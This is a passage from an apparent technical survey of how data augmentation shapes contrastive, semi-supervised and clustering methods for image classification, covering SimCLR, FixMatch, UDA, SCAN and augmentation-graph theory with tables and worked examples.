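| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| Background and position | 88.8 | 53.8 | 15.9 |
| Background and digit | 88.2 | 53.9 | 16.3 |
| All three | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |
| (Trained with labels instead) | 3.4 | 45.3 | 0.93 |

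When the views share one factor, the network learns that factor and little else. When they share the background and the digit, the digit error is 88.2%, no better than when they share the background alone. Sharing the digit also makes the network learn position less well. The position error is 13.7 pixels when the views share both digit and position, against 3.95 when they share only position. Tian and colleagues suggest that the encoder uses the background as a shortcut because it contains more bits of information than the digit.

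This result complicates the question of label information. Two views that share a background and a digit carry the same label information about the digit as two views that share only the digit, but only the second kind of pair produces a useful digit representation. To get the model to learn the digit, someone has to make the background differ between the views, which requires knowing that the background does not matter.

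One entry in the table does not fit the pattern. When the views shared only position, the digit error was 57.9%, far better than guessing, although the digit in one view gave no information about the digit in the other. So varying a factor between views does not always stop the network from learning it, perhaps because a network needs filters that respond to a digit's strokes in order to locate the digit.

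### Too much shared information, and too little

Tian and colleagues explain these results by the *mutual information* between the views, which is the number of bits by which knowing one view reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a program picks one of the eight images of circles and squares at random and makes two views of it, choosing new values for the altered attributes at random and separately for each view. If it alters nothing, the views share 3 bits, one each for shape, colour and side. If it alters colour, they share 2 bits. If it alters colour and side, they share only the 1 bit for shape, and if it alters all three attributes, they share nothing.

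For someone who wants to tell circles from squares, 1 bit about shape is ideal. With 2 or 3 bits the views also share things that are irrelevant to the task, which the network may learn instead. With 0 bits, what the task needs has gone. Tian and colleagues call the best point the sweet spot and write the rule for finding it as

$$\min_{v_1, v_2} I(v_1; v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y)$$

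Here $I$ is mutual information, $x$ is the original image, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the views, and $y$ is the label. The views should share as little information as possible while each keeps all the information the image contains about the label.

The constraint includes the label y, so the rule can't be used to choose views without knowing the labels. When Tian and colleagues trained a network without labels to reduce the information the views share, it usually removed too much. Measuring the amount of shared information is also not enough to tell whether the views are good. If the program alters shape and position, the two views share 1 bit, as in the ideal case, but that bit describes colour rather than the label.

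On real photographs, they changed the views gradually and plotted probe accuracy against an estimate of the mutual information. The plots often had the shape of an upside-down U:

| What they varied | Range | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two 64-pixel patches of one photograph | 64 to 384 pixels | 128 pixels |
| Strength of colour jitter on ImageNet | 0.125 to 2.5 | 1.0, as in SimCLR |
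| Smallest crop allowed on ImageNet, as a share of the image | Varied | 0.2 |

SimCLR allows crops as small as 8% of the image, a minimum also common in supervised training. In these runs, that minimum lowered accuracy by more than a point compared with a minimum of 20%. With a stronger set of augmentations that combined colour jitter, blur, and two other alterations, a ResNet-50 then reached 73.0% on the ImageNet probe, a record at the time.

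Other experiments did not give a neat U. When the two views were different colour channels of one image, accuracy kept rising as the estimated mutual information between them fell. In another experiment, one view was a blurred version of the image and the other was the fine detail that blurring removes. The estimate peaked at a certain amount of blur. Accuracy rose and then fell as the blur increased from that point, but only fell as the blur decreased. Two settings with the same estimate could therefore give quite different accuracies, and the paper describes mutual information as "not the whole story".

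The estimate itself is rough. It comes from the contrastive loss through the inequality

$$I(v_1; v_2) \ge \log K - \mathcal{L}$$

where K is the number of candidates among which the network looks for the partner and $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss. In the cat-and-truck batch there were three candidates and the loss was 0.38, which gives 1.10 − 0.38 = 0.72, or about 1.0 bit. Even a perfect network could not have pushed the estimate above log 3, or 1.6 bits.

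The same ceiling applies in large experiments. Each comparison for the crop and jitter plots had about 65,536 candidates, so the estimate could not exceed 16 bits. Identifying one photograph among ImageNet's 1.28 million takes 20.3 bits. If two views always reveal which photograph they came from, their true mutual information is at least 20.3 bits, and the estimate is more than 4 bits too low.

The estimate also depends on the network, since a weaker one has a higher loss on the same views. Tian and colleagues therefore changed only the views within each plot. Their numbers can rank the settings in one plot, but they don't measure how much two views have in common.

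The proof that the best views give the best representation assumes that the encoder keeps everything the two views share. In the moving-digit images, the backgrounds and digits both matched across views, but the encoder dropped the digit. The mutual-information account describes what an ideal encoder would keep, and the crowding-out happens because real encoders keep less.

*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports the same rise and fall but describes it through links between images instead of bits. Its experiments on synthetic data varied the size of random crops. Weak cropping left the learned features of images in the same class isolated from each other, while very strong cropping mixed the classes. With no augmentation, every image was isolated, and training only taught the network to tell individual images apart.

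### One image, a million crops

Some of what a network learns hardly depends on having many photographs. In *A Critical Analysis of Self-Supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) replaced ImageNet with a single picture. They made 1,281,167 training images from it, as many as ImageNet has, by taking random crops as small as a thousandth of the picture's area, then rotating them by up to 35 degrees, flipping them, shifting their colours and enlarging them. They trained AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, on these images and attached a linear probe after each layer to measure how well that layer's output could be used to classify ImageNet photographs.

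The experiments used three self-supervised methods that predate SimCLR. The table shows the results for DeepCluster, which alternates between grouping images into clusters and training the network to predict each image's cluster. "One image" refers to a single detailed photograph.

| Probe accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
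| DeepCluster, one image | 20.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| DeepCluster, 1,000 images | 19.5 | 29.8 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 26.8 |
| DeepCluster, all of ImageNet | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 30.6 |
| Trained with labels | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |

At the first layer, one image does at least as well as 1.28 million, with or without labels. At the second, it is within one percentage point of the full dataset. From the third layer on it falls behind, and at the fifth it reaches 21.0%, against 30.6% for the full dataset without labels and 50.5% with them. The first layers mostly detect edges and blobs of colour, which occur in almost any picture. Even a third picture, mostly sky and sea, gave results close to those of the detailed photograph. Deeper layers respond to larger and more specific patterns, and crops of one street scene do not contain a thousand kinds of object.

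Almost all of the benefit came from the alterations. In a smaller version of the experiment, the team trained a generative network on 50,000 images derived from one picture and probed it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With no alterations, the training set was 50,000 identical copies, and the fourth layer scored 47.8%, against 47.3% for random weights. Random rotation alone gave 47.5%, colour jitter 49.8% and random rescaling 59.1%. All three together gave 63.5%, and training with labels gave 75.9%. Rescaling mattered most here, whereas colour was critical for SimCLR. This method never matches two views, so it cannot use colour as a shortcut, and the alterations mainly supply variety.

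Asano and colleagues concluded that self-supervision could not close the gap with supervised training in the deeper layers, even with millions of images. That was a fair description of the methods they tested, but a year later the widest SimCLR network matched an ordinary supervised ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

A single image can teach a network more when a model trained on labels supplies the targets. Asano (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, used heavily altered patches of one picture to train a student network to copy the outputs of a teacher that had already learned ImageNet's classes from labels. The student then classified ImageNet photographs with over 69% accuracy, although the picture contained almost none of the 1,000 classes. The information about the classes came from the teacher, and the patches only had to be varied enough for the student to learn it from the teacher's outputs.

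### Which filters emerge from which augmentations

The early layers of Asano's networks learned similar edge detectors from very different training sets, which raises the question of how much such filters depend on the choice of augmentations. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, studied this in a network simple enough to analyse mathematically. It has one layer of 256 filters, followed by an average over the whole image and a linear layer with 32 outputs. They trained it contrastively on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and six sets of artificial images, with a range of augmentations.

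With nearly all of the augmentation sets, the filters became *sinusoids*, regular stripes that respond to one spacing and direction. This happened with shifted crops, with a mixture of crops, contrast inversion and blur, and even with no augmentation, when the two views were identical. Only the strong set in common use, which combines flips, crops of random size and proportions, and heavy colour jitter, produced localised filters, each responding to a pattern in one small area.

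The theory explains the stripes. The contrastive loss pulls positive pairs together and also spreads the representations of different images out evenly. Natural images vary far more in their coarse patterns than in their fine ones, so spreading the representations evenly means weakening the coarse patterns and amplifying the fine ones. Torralba and Weiss call this *partial whitening* because the network keeps only some of the patterns. If the augmentations also add noise, the finest patterns become unreliable because they are weak, and the network does best to concentrate on medium-sized patterns.

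They checked how much this accounted for by skipping the training. They took the 32 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most and rescaled them to have similar variance, which is called whitening. For most augmentations, a nearest-neighbour classifier did about as well on the whitened values as on the trained network's output. The whitened values are not invariant to most of the augmentations, so most of the improvement from training did not come from invariance. The strong set was again the exception, because its localised filters captured more than whitening does.

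Torralba and Weiss conclude that such augmentations are "not necessarily teaching the CNN to be invariant", and that they guide it towards a representation that vision researchers had already recommended. They also point out that invariance is easy to get by hand. Converting an image to grey and evening out its local contrast makes it unaffected by colour jitter, but not especially good for recognising objects. Their networks are far less accurate than modern ones, so the finding may not carry over to deeper layers. The finding does show that a gain in probe accuracy after adding an augmentation is not by itself evidence that invariance to that augmentation was useful.

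### Measuring how far a representation moves

Two networks can also have the same probe accuracy but represent images differently. He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, compared the representations themselves. They trained networks on labelled CIFAR-10 images, changing only the augmentation, and gave each network the same 10,000 unaltered test images. One layer's outputs for these images form a cloud of 10,000 points, and the distance between two networks is how much the shapes of their clouds differ.

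To compute it, they move both clouds so that they are centred on zero, scale them to the same overall size, and rotate or reflect one until it overlaps the other as well as possible. If $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the centred and scaled clouds, written as tables with one row for each image, the distance is

$$\rho = \arccos\left(\max_{O}\ \mathrm{Tr}\left(Z_2^{\top} Z_1 O\right)\right)$$

where O runs over all rotations and reflections. The trace, Tr, adds up the products of matching entries and is 1 for a perfect overlap. The distance is an angle, from 0 for identical shapes to about 1.57 radians.

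For example, suppose a layer has two units and places a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a blue square at the corners of a square, with shape along one axis and colour along the other. A network that places them at the corners of a larger, tilted square is at distance 0 from the original, since rotation and scaling don't change what a linear classifier could read off. If a network trained with some recolouring halves the spread along the colour axis, its distance is 0.32. If another network ignores colour completely, the four points merge into two and the distance is 0.79.

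He, Williams and Harvey trained a series of networks from the same random starting point, adding more noise to the images for each one. With the rotation step, the networks formed an orderly path from no noise to the most noise, but no order was visible without it. The path was regular enough for a linear model to predict how much noise a network had seen in training from its response to clean images alone.

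The next experiment used eight augmentations at four strengths each: rotation, shear, colour jitter, greyscale, two kinds of noise, random cropping and cutout. As the strength of each augmentation increased, the representation moved further from that of the network trained without augmentation. The paths for different augmentations started out at angles of roughly 60 to 81 degrees to each other. Two random directions in a space with about a million dimensions are almost always very close to 90 degrees apart, so the augmentations have something in common but are far from interchangeable. The paths for similar types, such as the geometric ones, tended to lie closer together.

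The team averaged the predictions of networks trained with two different augmentations, which usually gives higher accuracy than the two networks have on average. The gain tended to be larger when the angle between the networks' paths was larger, as one would expect if networks that have moved in different directions make different mistakes.

Small augmentations did not always change a representation more than a new random starting point did. In an experiment that added noise to a square patch of each image, the noise had the larger effect only when its strength exceeded about 0.2. Below that level, a difference between two networks trained with different augmentations could just as well be due to chance.

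The effect also varied with depth. When the program turned 3% of training images grey, the test images whose representations changed most in an early layer seemed to share features such as bright backgrounds and diagonal edges. Near the output, the most affected images had no obvious pattern.

All these networks learned from labels, which kept them to the same ten classes whatever the augmentation. SimCLR trains without labels, so its augmentations can probably change a representation more, but He, Williams and Harvey did not test self-supervised training.

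## How many labels can augmentations replace?

If augmentations carry label information, a network that has trained with them should need fewer labels afterwards. Theory predicts this too. *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (Oberman, 2026) gives a bound on the expected error that falls with more labels and with fewer augmentations that cross class boundaries.

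The number of labels that augmentations replace is hard to measure, because a larger network or more unlabelled images also reduce the need for labels. Isolating their effect requires a comparison that changes only the augmentations, and the best-known few-label results do not come from such comparisons.

### Fine-tuning on 1% or 10% of ImageNet's labels

After training SimCLR on all of ImageNet without labels, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole encoder on 1% of the labels, about 13 images per class. They reported top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

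| Network | Top-5 accuracy, 1% of labels | Top-5 accuracy, 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels only | 48.4 | 80.4 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Twice as wide, SimCLR | 83.0 | 91.2 |
| Four times as wide, SimCLR | 85.8 | 92.6 |

SimCLR's 85.8% is 37 points above the score of the network that learned only from labels, but 10 of those points come from using a wider network. The other 27 cannot be attributed to the augmentations alone, because SimCLR also learned from 1.28 million unlabelled images and the labels-only network used augmentations of its own.

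The follow-up, SimCLRv2, shows the effect of network size more clearly. In *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) kept SimCLR's augmentations and trained networks of 13 sizes. The table gives ordinary (top-1) accuracy for three of them. The larger two also have a channel-wise attention mechanism.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Fine-tuned, 1% of labels | Fine-tuned, 10% of labels | Supervised, all labels |
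|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 | 57.9 | 68.4 | 76.6 |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide | 140 | 70.6 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| ResNet-152, three times as wide | 795 | 74.9 | 80.1 | 80.5 |

With the augmentations fixed, increasing the network's size alone adds 17 points at 1% of the labels, but only 4 points to supervised training on all of them. The largest network does almost as well with 10% of the labels as with all of them, while the ResNet-50 does 8 points worse with 10%.

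SimCLRv2 then uses the unlabelled images a second time, to train a student network to copy the class probabilities of the fine-tuned network, which acts as the teacher. This raised the largest network's accuracy to 76.6% with 1% of the labels and 80.9% with 10%, which was a record in 2020.

Most of the student's accuracy at this stage came from the unlabelled images. A ResNet-50 student trained from scratch on 1% of the labels reached 12.3% accuracy. Adding the teacher's outputs for those same labelled images raised this to 23.6%, and adding its outputs for the unlabelled images raised it to 69.0%. The students were all trained with only crops and flips, so stronger augmentation cannot explain the gain. The teacher's knowledge came from SimCLR pretraining, but the student needed many images to copy it.

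More recent results have the same limitation. *Self-Organizing Visual Prototypes for Non-Parametric Representation Learning* (2025) reports accuracy about one point above iBOT's with 1% of ImageNet's labels, but the gap closes as the number of labels increases. In *Semi-Supervised Masked Autoencoders*, Faysal, Rostami and colleagues (2026) beat a supervised vision transformer by 9.24 points on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels. They combined masked image modelling with labels predicted by the network, and found that when they added the predicted labels to training mattered as much as how the network produced them.

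Yann, Zhang and Xing (2025) report in *SemiOccam* over 95% accuracy on two of three common datasets, using four labels per class and minutes of training. Training this short probably relies on a pretrained network. They also found that duplicate images in STL-10 leak data in semi-supervised experiments, which train on labelled and unlabelled images together. This casts doubt on older results on that dataset. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) finds that even a large pretrained model can gain from unlabelled images of the task at hand, but only with a method designed for such models.

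None of these comparisons changes the augmentations alone.

### Changing only the augmentation

Xie and colleagues changed only the augmentations. Their method, Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), is a form of *consistency training* that uses unlabelled images and altered copies of them. They ran it on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and three kinds of alteration, and also trained with the same alterations on all 50,000 labels. RandAugment, the strongest of the three, picks operations at random from the list that AutoAugment searches.

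| Alteration | Error with 50,000 labels (%) | Error with 4,000 labels and consistency training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Crop and flip | 5.36 | 10.94 |
| Cutout | 4.42 | 5.43 |
| RandAugment | 4.23 | 4.32 |

The choice of augmentation changes the error by about one point with all 50,000 labels and by more than six points with 4,000. The clearest evidence that augmentation can save labels is that RandAugment with 4,000 labels beats cropping and flipping with 50,000. In that sense, the better augmentation replaced 46,000 labels.

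The count of 4,000 labels leaves out some label information, though. RandAugment needs no search on labelled data, but Xie and colleagues chose their augmentations for their success in supervised learning with far more labels.

On ImageNet with 10% of the labels, a ResNet-50 reached 55.1% accuracy with standard augmentation, 58.8% with RandAugment on the labelled images, and 68.8% with consistency training on the unlabelled images as well. RandAugment added under 4 points on labelled images alone. The further 10 points needed both the augmentation and the unlabelled images, and no run used weaker augmentation to separate their effects.

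The error also depends on the network. With RandAugment and 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, increasing the network from 1.5 million to 26 million parameters cut the error from 4.3% to 2.7%.

Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, which they altered by translating sentences into another language and back. With only 20 labelled film reviews, consistency training cut the error of a network with random starting weights from 43.3% to 25.2%, and that of BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, from 6.5% to 4.2%. Pretraining replaced far more labels here than the altered copies did.

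### FixMatch

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) simplified consistency training. Each training step uses 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones. The network trains in the ordinary way on the labelled images after a weak alteration (a random flip and a shift of up to 12.5% of the image).

The program makes two copies of each unlabelled image, one weakly altered and one strongly altered. The strong alteration is a series of random distortions followed by cutout. The network classifies the weak copy. If it gives some class a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the image's *pseudo-label*. Otherwise the image is left out of the step. Training then pushes the network to predict the pseudo-label from the strong copy. The loss on the unlabelled images is

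$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{b=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left(\max(q_b) \ge t\right)\, \mathrm{H}\left(\hat{q}_b,\; p(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\right)$$

where M is the number of unlabelled images in the step, $q_b$ is the prediction for the weak copy of image $u_b$, $\hat{q}_b$ is its most likely class, t is the threshold of 0.95, and $p(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))$ is the prediction for the strong copy. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and H is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

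For example, suppose the network gives the weakly augmented copy of a photograph a 97% chance of being a cat and the strongly augmented copy only 40%. The pseudo-label is "cat" and the loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. If the weak copy had scored 80%, below the threshold, the photograph would have added nothing to the loss. Few predictions pass the threshold early in training, so the network learns mostly from the labelled images then and uses more of the unlabelled ones as its confidence grows.

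The method relies on the designers' knowledge of the images. Sohn and colleagues flip images in every dataset except SVHN, a collection of photographed digits, presumably because most digits look wrong when mirrored.

Earlier methods were rerun with the same network and code. The table shows each method's error on CIFAR-10 and how strongly it alters the copy that the network has to classify.

| Method | Alteration | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
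|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Teacher | Weak | not run | 32.3 | 9.2 |
| MixMatch | Weak, plus blended images | 47.5 | 11.1 | 6.4 |
| UDA | Strong | 29.1 | 8.8 | 4.9 |
| ReMixMatch | Strong, plus blended images | 19.1 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| FixMatch | Strong | 11.4 | 5.1 | 4.3 |

FixMatch classifies 88.6% of images correctly with four labels per class. Methods with strong alterations do better, and their lead grows as the number of labels falls, but the methods also differ in other ways. An exception is SVHN with 40 labels, where UDA had a higher error than MixMatch (52.6% against 42.6%).

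With one random label per class, accuracy over 16 runs ranged from 49% to 85%, with a median of 64%. To see whether the choice of labelled images caused the spread, Sohn and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 by how typical each image is of its class. The median rose to 78% when the ten labelled examples were the most typical images, and accuracy stayed at 10%, which is chance, when they were the least typical. The amount of information in one label per class therefore depends on which images are labelled. The ordering came from models trained on all the labels, so nobody could choose examples this way in practice.

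The ablations change only the alterations, on a single set of 250 labels where FixMatch has an error of 4.84%:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Strong alteration without cutout | 6.15% error |
| Cutout as the only strong alteration | 6.15% error |
| Weak alteration in place of strong | Accuracy peaks at 45%, then collapses to 12% |
| Strong alteration in place of weak, for the pseudo-label | Training diverges early |
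| No alteration for the pseudo-label | The network overfits its own guesses |

The collapse to 12% in the ablation shows that FixMatch in particular depends on altering one copy more strongly than the other. When both alterations are weak, the network mostly learns to repeat its own confident guesses, and little corrects the wrong ones. The drop of about 83 points does not measure the value of strong augmentation in general, since Mean Teacher and MixMatch use weak alterations and reach 68% and 89% with 250 labels.

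The two cutout rows are a fairer measure. Removing part of the strong augmentation raised the error by 1.3 points, but the method still worked.

### Clustering with no training labels

An extreme test is to train without any labels and ask whether the resulting groups match the classes. Ji, Henriques and Vedaldi (2018), in *Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation*, trained a network (IIC) to assign each image to one of C clusters so that the cluster of an image and the cluster of its altered copy share as much information as possible:

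$$I(z; z') = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sum_{c'=1}^{C} P_{cc'} \ln \frac{P_{cc'}}{P_c P_{c'}}$$

Here $P_{cc'}$ is the share of pairs in which the image lands in cluster c and its copy in cluster c′, and $P_c$ and $P_{c'}$ are the overall shares of the two clusters. Suppose half the images show cats, half show trucks, and there are two clusters. If the network separates cats from trucks and puts every copy in the same cluster as its original, the information is ln 2, or 0.69. If it puts everything in one cluster, the information is 0, so the objective rules out this collapse.

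But splitting the photographs into dark and bright would also score 0.69 if the alterations preserved brightness, just as several labellings of the eight circles and squares remained consistent with recolouring.

IIC reached 61.7% on CIFAR-10. *SCAN* (Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues, 2020) argues that methods like this, which learn features and clusters together, tend to rely on colour and other low-level features. SCAN separates the two steps. It first trains a network with SimCLR and finds each image's 20 nearest neighbours in the learned representation. Next it trains the network to put each image in the same cluster as its neighbours, with a loss term that spreads images across all the clusters. Finally, it treats assignments with over 99% confidence as labels and trains on strongly altered copies of those images, much as FixMatch does.

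These methods produce clusters without class names, so measuring their accuracy requires labels at test time. SCAN uses *Hungarian matching*, which pairs each cluster with one class in whichever way gets the most test images right. Suppose there are 100 cats, 100 dogs and 100 trucks. Cluster 1 holds 55 cats and 45 dogs, cluster 2 holds 45 cats, 50 dogs and 5 trucks, and cluster 3 holds 5 dogs and 95 trucks. The best matching pairs cluster 1 with cat, cluster 2 with dog and cluster 3 with truck, which gets 200 of 300 images right, or 67%.

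With ten classes there are about 3.6 million ways to match clusters to classes, so choosing one uses at most 22 bits of label information, roughly as much as seven labelled images provide. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the maximum is about 8,500 bits, or 860 labelled images. SCAN also uses label information when it sets the number of clusters to the true number of classes. This matters less, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.2% with 20 clusters, several of which could share a class, compared with 87.6% with 10.

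| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIC | 61.7 | 25.7 | 59.6 |
| SCAN's clustering step, altered copies only | 56.3 | 24.6 | 47.7 |
| SCAN's clustering step, with 5 neighbours | 79.3 | 41.1 | 69.8 |
| SCAN, all steps | 87.6 | 45.9 | 76.7 |
| Trained with labels | 93.8 | 80.0 | 80.6 |

Training on altered copies alone falls well short of supervised training, and pairs of different photographs close much of the gap. Those pairs come from the SimCLR representation, so they depend on the augmentations as well as the network and the images. Van Gansbeke and colleagues replaced SimCLR with a network that predicts how far an image has been rotated and does not pull altered copies together. Final accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.6% to 74.3%. The images and clustering method stayed the same, but the pretraining loss changed along with the augmentations.

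They also ran a comparison that changed only the augmentations. In the clustering step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.8% with RandAugment and 78.7% with SimCLR's augmentations. When they used SimCLR's augmentations in the final step too, accuracy dropped to 10%, much like FixMatch without its strong augmentations.

On all of ImageNet, SCAN classified 39.9% of images correctly. A ResNet-50 trained only on 1% of the labels got 25.4%, and SimCLR with the same 1% got 48.3%. Many of SCAN's mistakes stayed within a broad category, such as confusing one dog breed with another, as one would expect when augmentations don't determine which groups to merge. Van Gansbeke and colleagues note that CIFAR-100's broad classes are also ambiguous, since carnivores and omnivores can be sensibly grouped in more than one way.

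### How many extra images is an augmentation worth?

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, put a number on the saving in supervised training. They trained a ResNet-18 without augmentation on subsets of CINIC-10, a dataset of about 190,000 small photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and fitted a curve of accuracy against the number of images. They did the same with each augmentation. If $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the curve without augmentation and $f_{\text{aug}}$ the curve with it, the augmentation is worth

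$$f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\left(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\right) - x$$

extra images when the training set has x. The network, the number of training steps and the source of the images stay fixed, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons available.

The table gives the result as a ratio for 48,000 training images. A ratio of 1.88 for horizontal flips means that a network trained with flips did as well as one trained without them on 1.88 × 48,000, or about 90,000, images. The ratio counts labelled images, so it doesn't separate the value of the extra labels from the value of the extra pictures. CIFAR-10-C is a version of CIFAR-10 with corruptions such as noise and blur.

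| Alteration | Tested on CINIC-10 | Tested on CIFAR-10 | Tested on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 1.88 | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| Random crops | 2.59 | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Flips and crops | 3.79 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| Vertical flips | 1.25 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 1.40 | More than any number of images |
| TrivialAug (one random operation per image) | 2.12 | 4.78 (extrapolated) | More than any number of images |

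On CINIC-10, training with flips and crops together is like having almost four times as much data, while training with blur is like having a quarter less. On corrupted test images, blurring the training images helps more than any amount of extra clean data, and flips and crops do harm. An augmentation's value therefore depends on the images the network will be used on.

Whether images are altered at random matters, as well as how they are altered. When the team turned every training image upside down, instead of flipping half of them at random, the ratio on CINIC-10 was 0.05, as if they had kept 2,400 of the 48,000 images. Including both the upright and the upside-down copy of each image gave a ratio of 1.30.

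Some of the gain from augmentation comes from something other than label information. If an augmentation helped only by making the network invariant, building the invariance into the network should help just as much. Geiping and colleagues built flip-invariant networks in three ways, but ordinary networks trained with random flips did better on small and medium datasets. The invariant networks caught up only as the data grew.

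In another experiment, each of ten classes consisted of rotated copies of a single photograph. Flips and crops cannot produce a rotated copy, so they reveal nothing about which images the classes contain. Both still improved accuracy, crops by a large margin. The team attributes this to random alterations keeping training noisy until late, which steers it towards solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The exchange rate includes both this effect and whatever the alteration reveals about the classes, so it probably overstates how much the alteration reveals.

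The rates also depend on the amount of data and the network. Wider networks gain more from augmentation. A combination of TrivialAug, flips and crops helps most on small datasets, but its benefit shrinks fastest as real images are added, because many of the images it produces look unlike anything in the data. Horizontal flips help less at first, but according to the fitted curves they keep helping up to about 350,000 images.

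## How does the theory link augmentations to classification accuracy?

SimCLR's positive pairs are always views of the same photograph, yet its representations place different cats near one another, well enough for a linear probe to tell cats from trucks. A theory of augmentation has to explain how matching views of the same photograph also groups different photographs by class. The usual explanation treats views as points joined by links. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) uses this explanation to bound the error of a linear probe.

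### The augmentation graph

The *augmentation graph* has one node for every view that the augmentations could make from any image in the population. The weight of the link between views x and x′ is

$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\left[A(x \mid \bar{x})\, A(x' \mid \bar{x})\right]$$

where $\bar{x}$ is a random original image and $A(x \mid \bar{x})$ is the probability that the augmentations turn $\bar{x}$ into x. The weight is therefore the probability that a random positive pair consists of x and x′, and all the weights add up to 1. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog have a weight of practically zero, because no photograph yields both. Two crops of grey fur that differ slightly in tint have a positive weight, because one photograph could yield both.

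A chain of links can connect two images that share no view. HaoChen and colleagues give the example of two very different French bulldogs, joined by a sequence of other bulldogs in which each resembles the next. The dogs in between need not appear in the training set. The graph covers the whole population because two training photographs almost never yield exactly the same view, so a graph of those photographs alone would have almost no links. The network has to connect the training photographs by giving similar outputs to similar views.

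A *cluster* is a group of views with many links among themselves and few to other views. Spectral clustering, a much older method, finds clusters from the eigenvectors of a matrix of link weights. HaoChen and colleagues proved that contrastive training with a suitable loss finds the same eigenvectors.

### Four images, two shapes and two colours

For example, suppose the only possible views are a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a blue square, all equally common. For each positive pair, the program picks one attribute to alter: colour with probability 3/4 or shape with probability 1/4. It then draws a new value for that attribute at random, separately for each view. (To fit the formula, count the pick as part of $\bar{x}$.) In units of 1/32, the weights are:

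| | Red circle | Blue circle | Red square | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Red square | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Each row adds up to 8. Dividing every weight by 8 gives the *normalised* matrix. (In general, the entry for x and x′ is $w_{xx'}/\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}$, where $w_x$ is the total weight at x.)

An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of numbers, one for each view, that the matrix only rescales. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue. Here, the partner's value is on average the view's own value multiplied by the eigenvalue. The shape pattern is +1 for circles and −1 for squares. The partner of a red circle is a circle with probability 7/8 and a square with probability 1/8, so its average value, and hence the eigenvalue, is 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75. The colour pattern is +1 for red and −1 for blue.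 The partner of a red circle is red with probability 5/8, so the eigenvalue is 5/8 − 3/8 = 0.25.

| Pattern | Red circle | Blue circle | Red square | Blue square | Eigenvalue | Eigenvalue with weights 3 and 1 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Colour | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Shape and colour combined | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

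A representation with two numbers per view can hold two patterns, and spectral clustering takes the two with the largest eigenvalues. These are the constant and the shape, so colour is lost and the red and blue circles get the same representation. If the program instead alters shape three times as often as colour, the weights 3 and 1 swap, and the representation keeps colour and loses shape, although the images are the same.

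Adding a third number to the representation would recover the pattern with eigenvalue 0.25. In this theory, the augmentations determine the ranking of the patterns, and the size of the representation determines how many of the top-ranked patterns it includes.

### The spectral contrastive loss

The loss that HaoChen and colleagues designed to find these patterns is

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unrelated}}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(v)\right)^2\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{partners}}\left[f(x)^\top f(x')\right]$$

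The first average is over a view x and a view v of another randomly drawn image, and the second is over positive pairs x and x′. Minimising the loss makes the dot product large for positive pairs and close to zero for unrelated views. SimCLR's loss has much the same structure, but uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials instead of the average of squares.

The link to eigenvectors takes a few lines. Suppose we want a vector $u_x$ for each view such that the dot products reproduce the normalised matrix as closely as possible. This means minimising

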